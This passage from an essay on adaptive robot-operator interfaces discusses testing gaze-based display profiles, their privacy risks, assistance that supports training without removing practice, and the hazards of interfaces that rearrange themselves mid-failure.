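Attune is further from being a tested adaptive interface than the shrinking explanations are. Khanna and colleagues varied the explanations people received and measured how well they handled failures. Zhou and colleagues used recorded videos, so nobody could intervene, and they didn't measure whether anyone noticed a failure. The next test would be to compare how many failures people catch with a display based on their own profile and with one based on someone else's. If they catch the same number with both, matching the display to the person's profile doesn't help.

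Such profiles also create a privacy risk, because an employer could use eye-tracking data to monitor staff. Zhou and colleagues recommend stating the data's purpose and limiting who can see it and how long it is kept. Operators who expect to be judged by their gaze might also start looking where they think they should, which would make the profile less useful.

### Help that also teaches

Some forms of adaptation can support training. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* uses a robot's assistance to estimate which parts of a task a learner would benefit most from practising. For example, a tunnel operator who reads the map well but often leaves the robot facing the wrong way could practise setting waypoints and skip the map exercises.

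The same assistance can prevent novices from learning if it never stops. A novice who always accepts the suggested waypoint gets little practice at choosing one. This is a new form of the lost practice that Bainbridge described. In the simulator, the trainee could choose a waypoint before seeing the suggestion. During real work, the suggestion can come first because a good result matters more than learning.

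An interface that changes automatically can also cause problems. If it rearranges the screen during a failure because it detects that the operator is struggling, the operator has to find everything again while handling the failure. Operators with different displays may also misunderstand each other during a handover. It would be safer to change the layout only between shifts, keep emergency controls in the same place for everyone, and let operators choose how much explanation they see. Novices may choose badly, so the system could start them with full explanations and let them reduce the detail once they have handled a few simulated failures without it.
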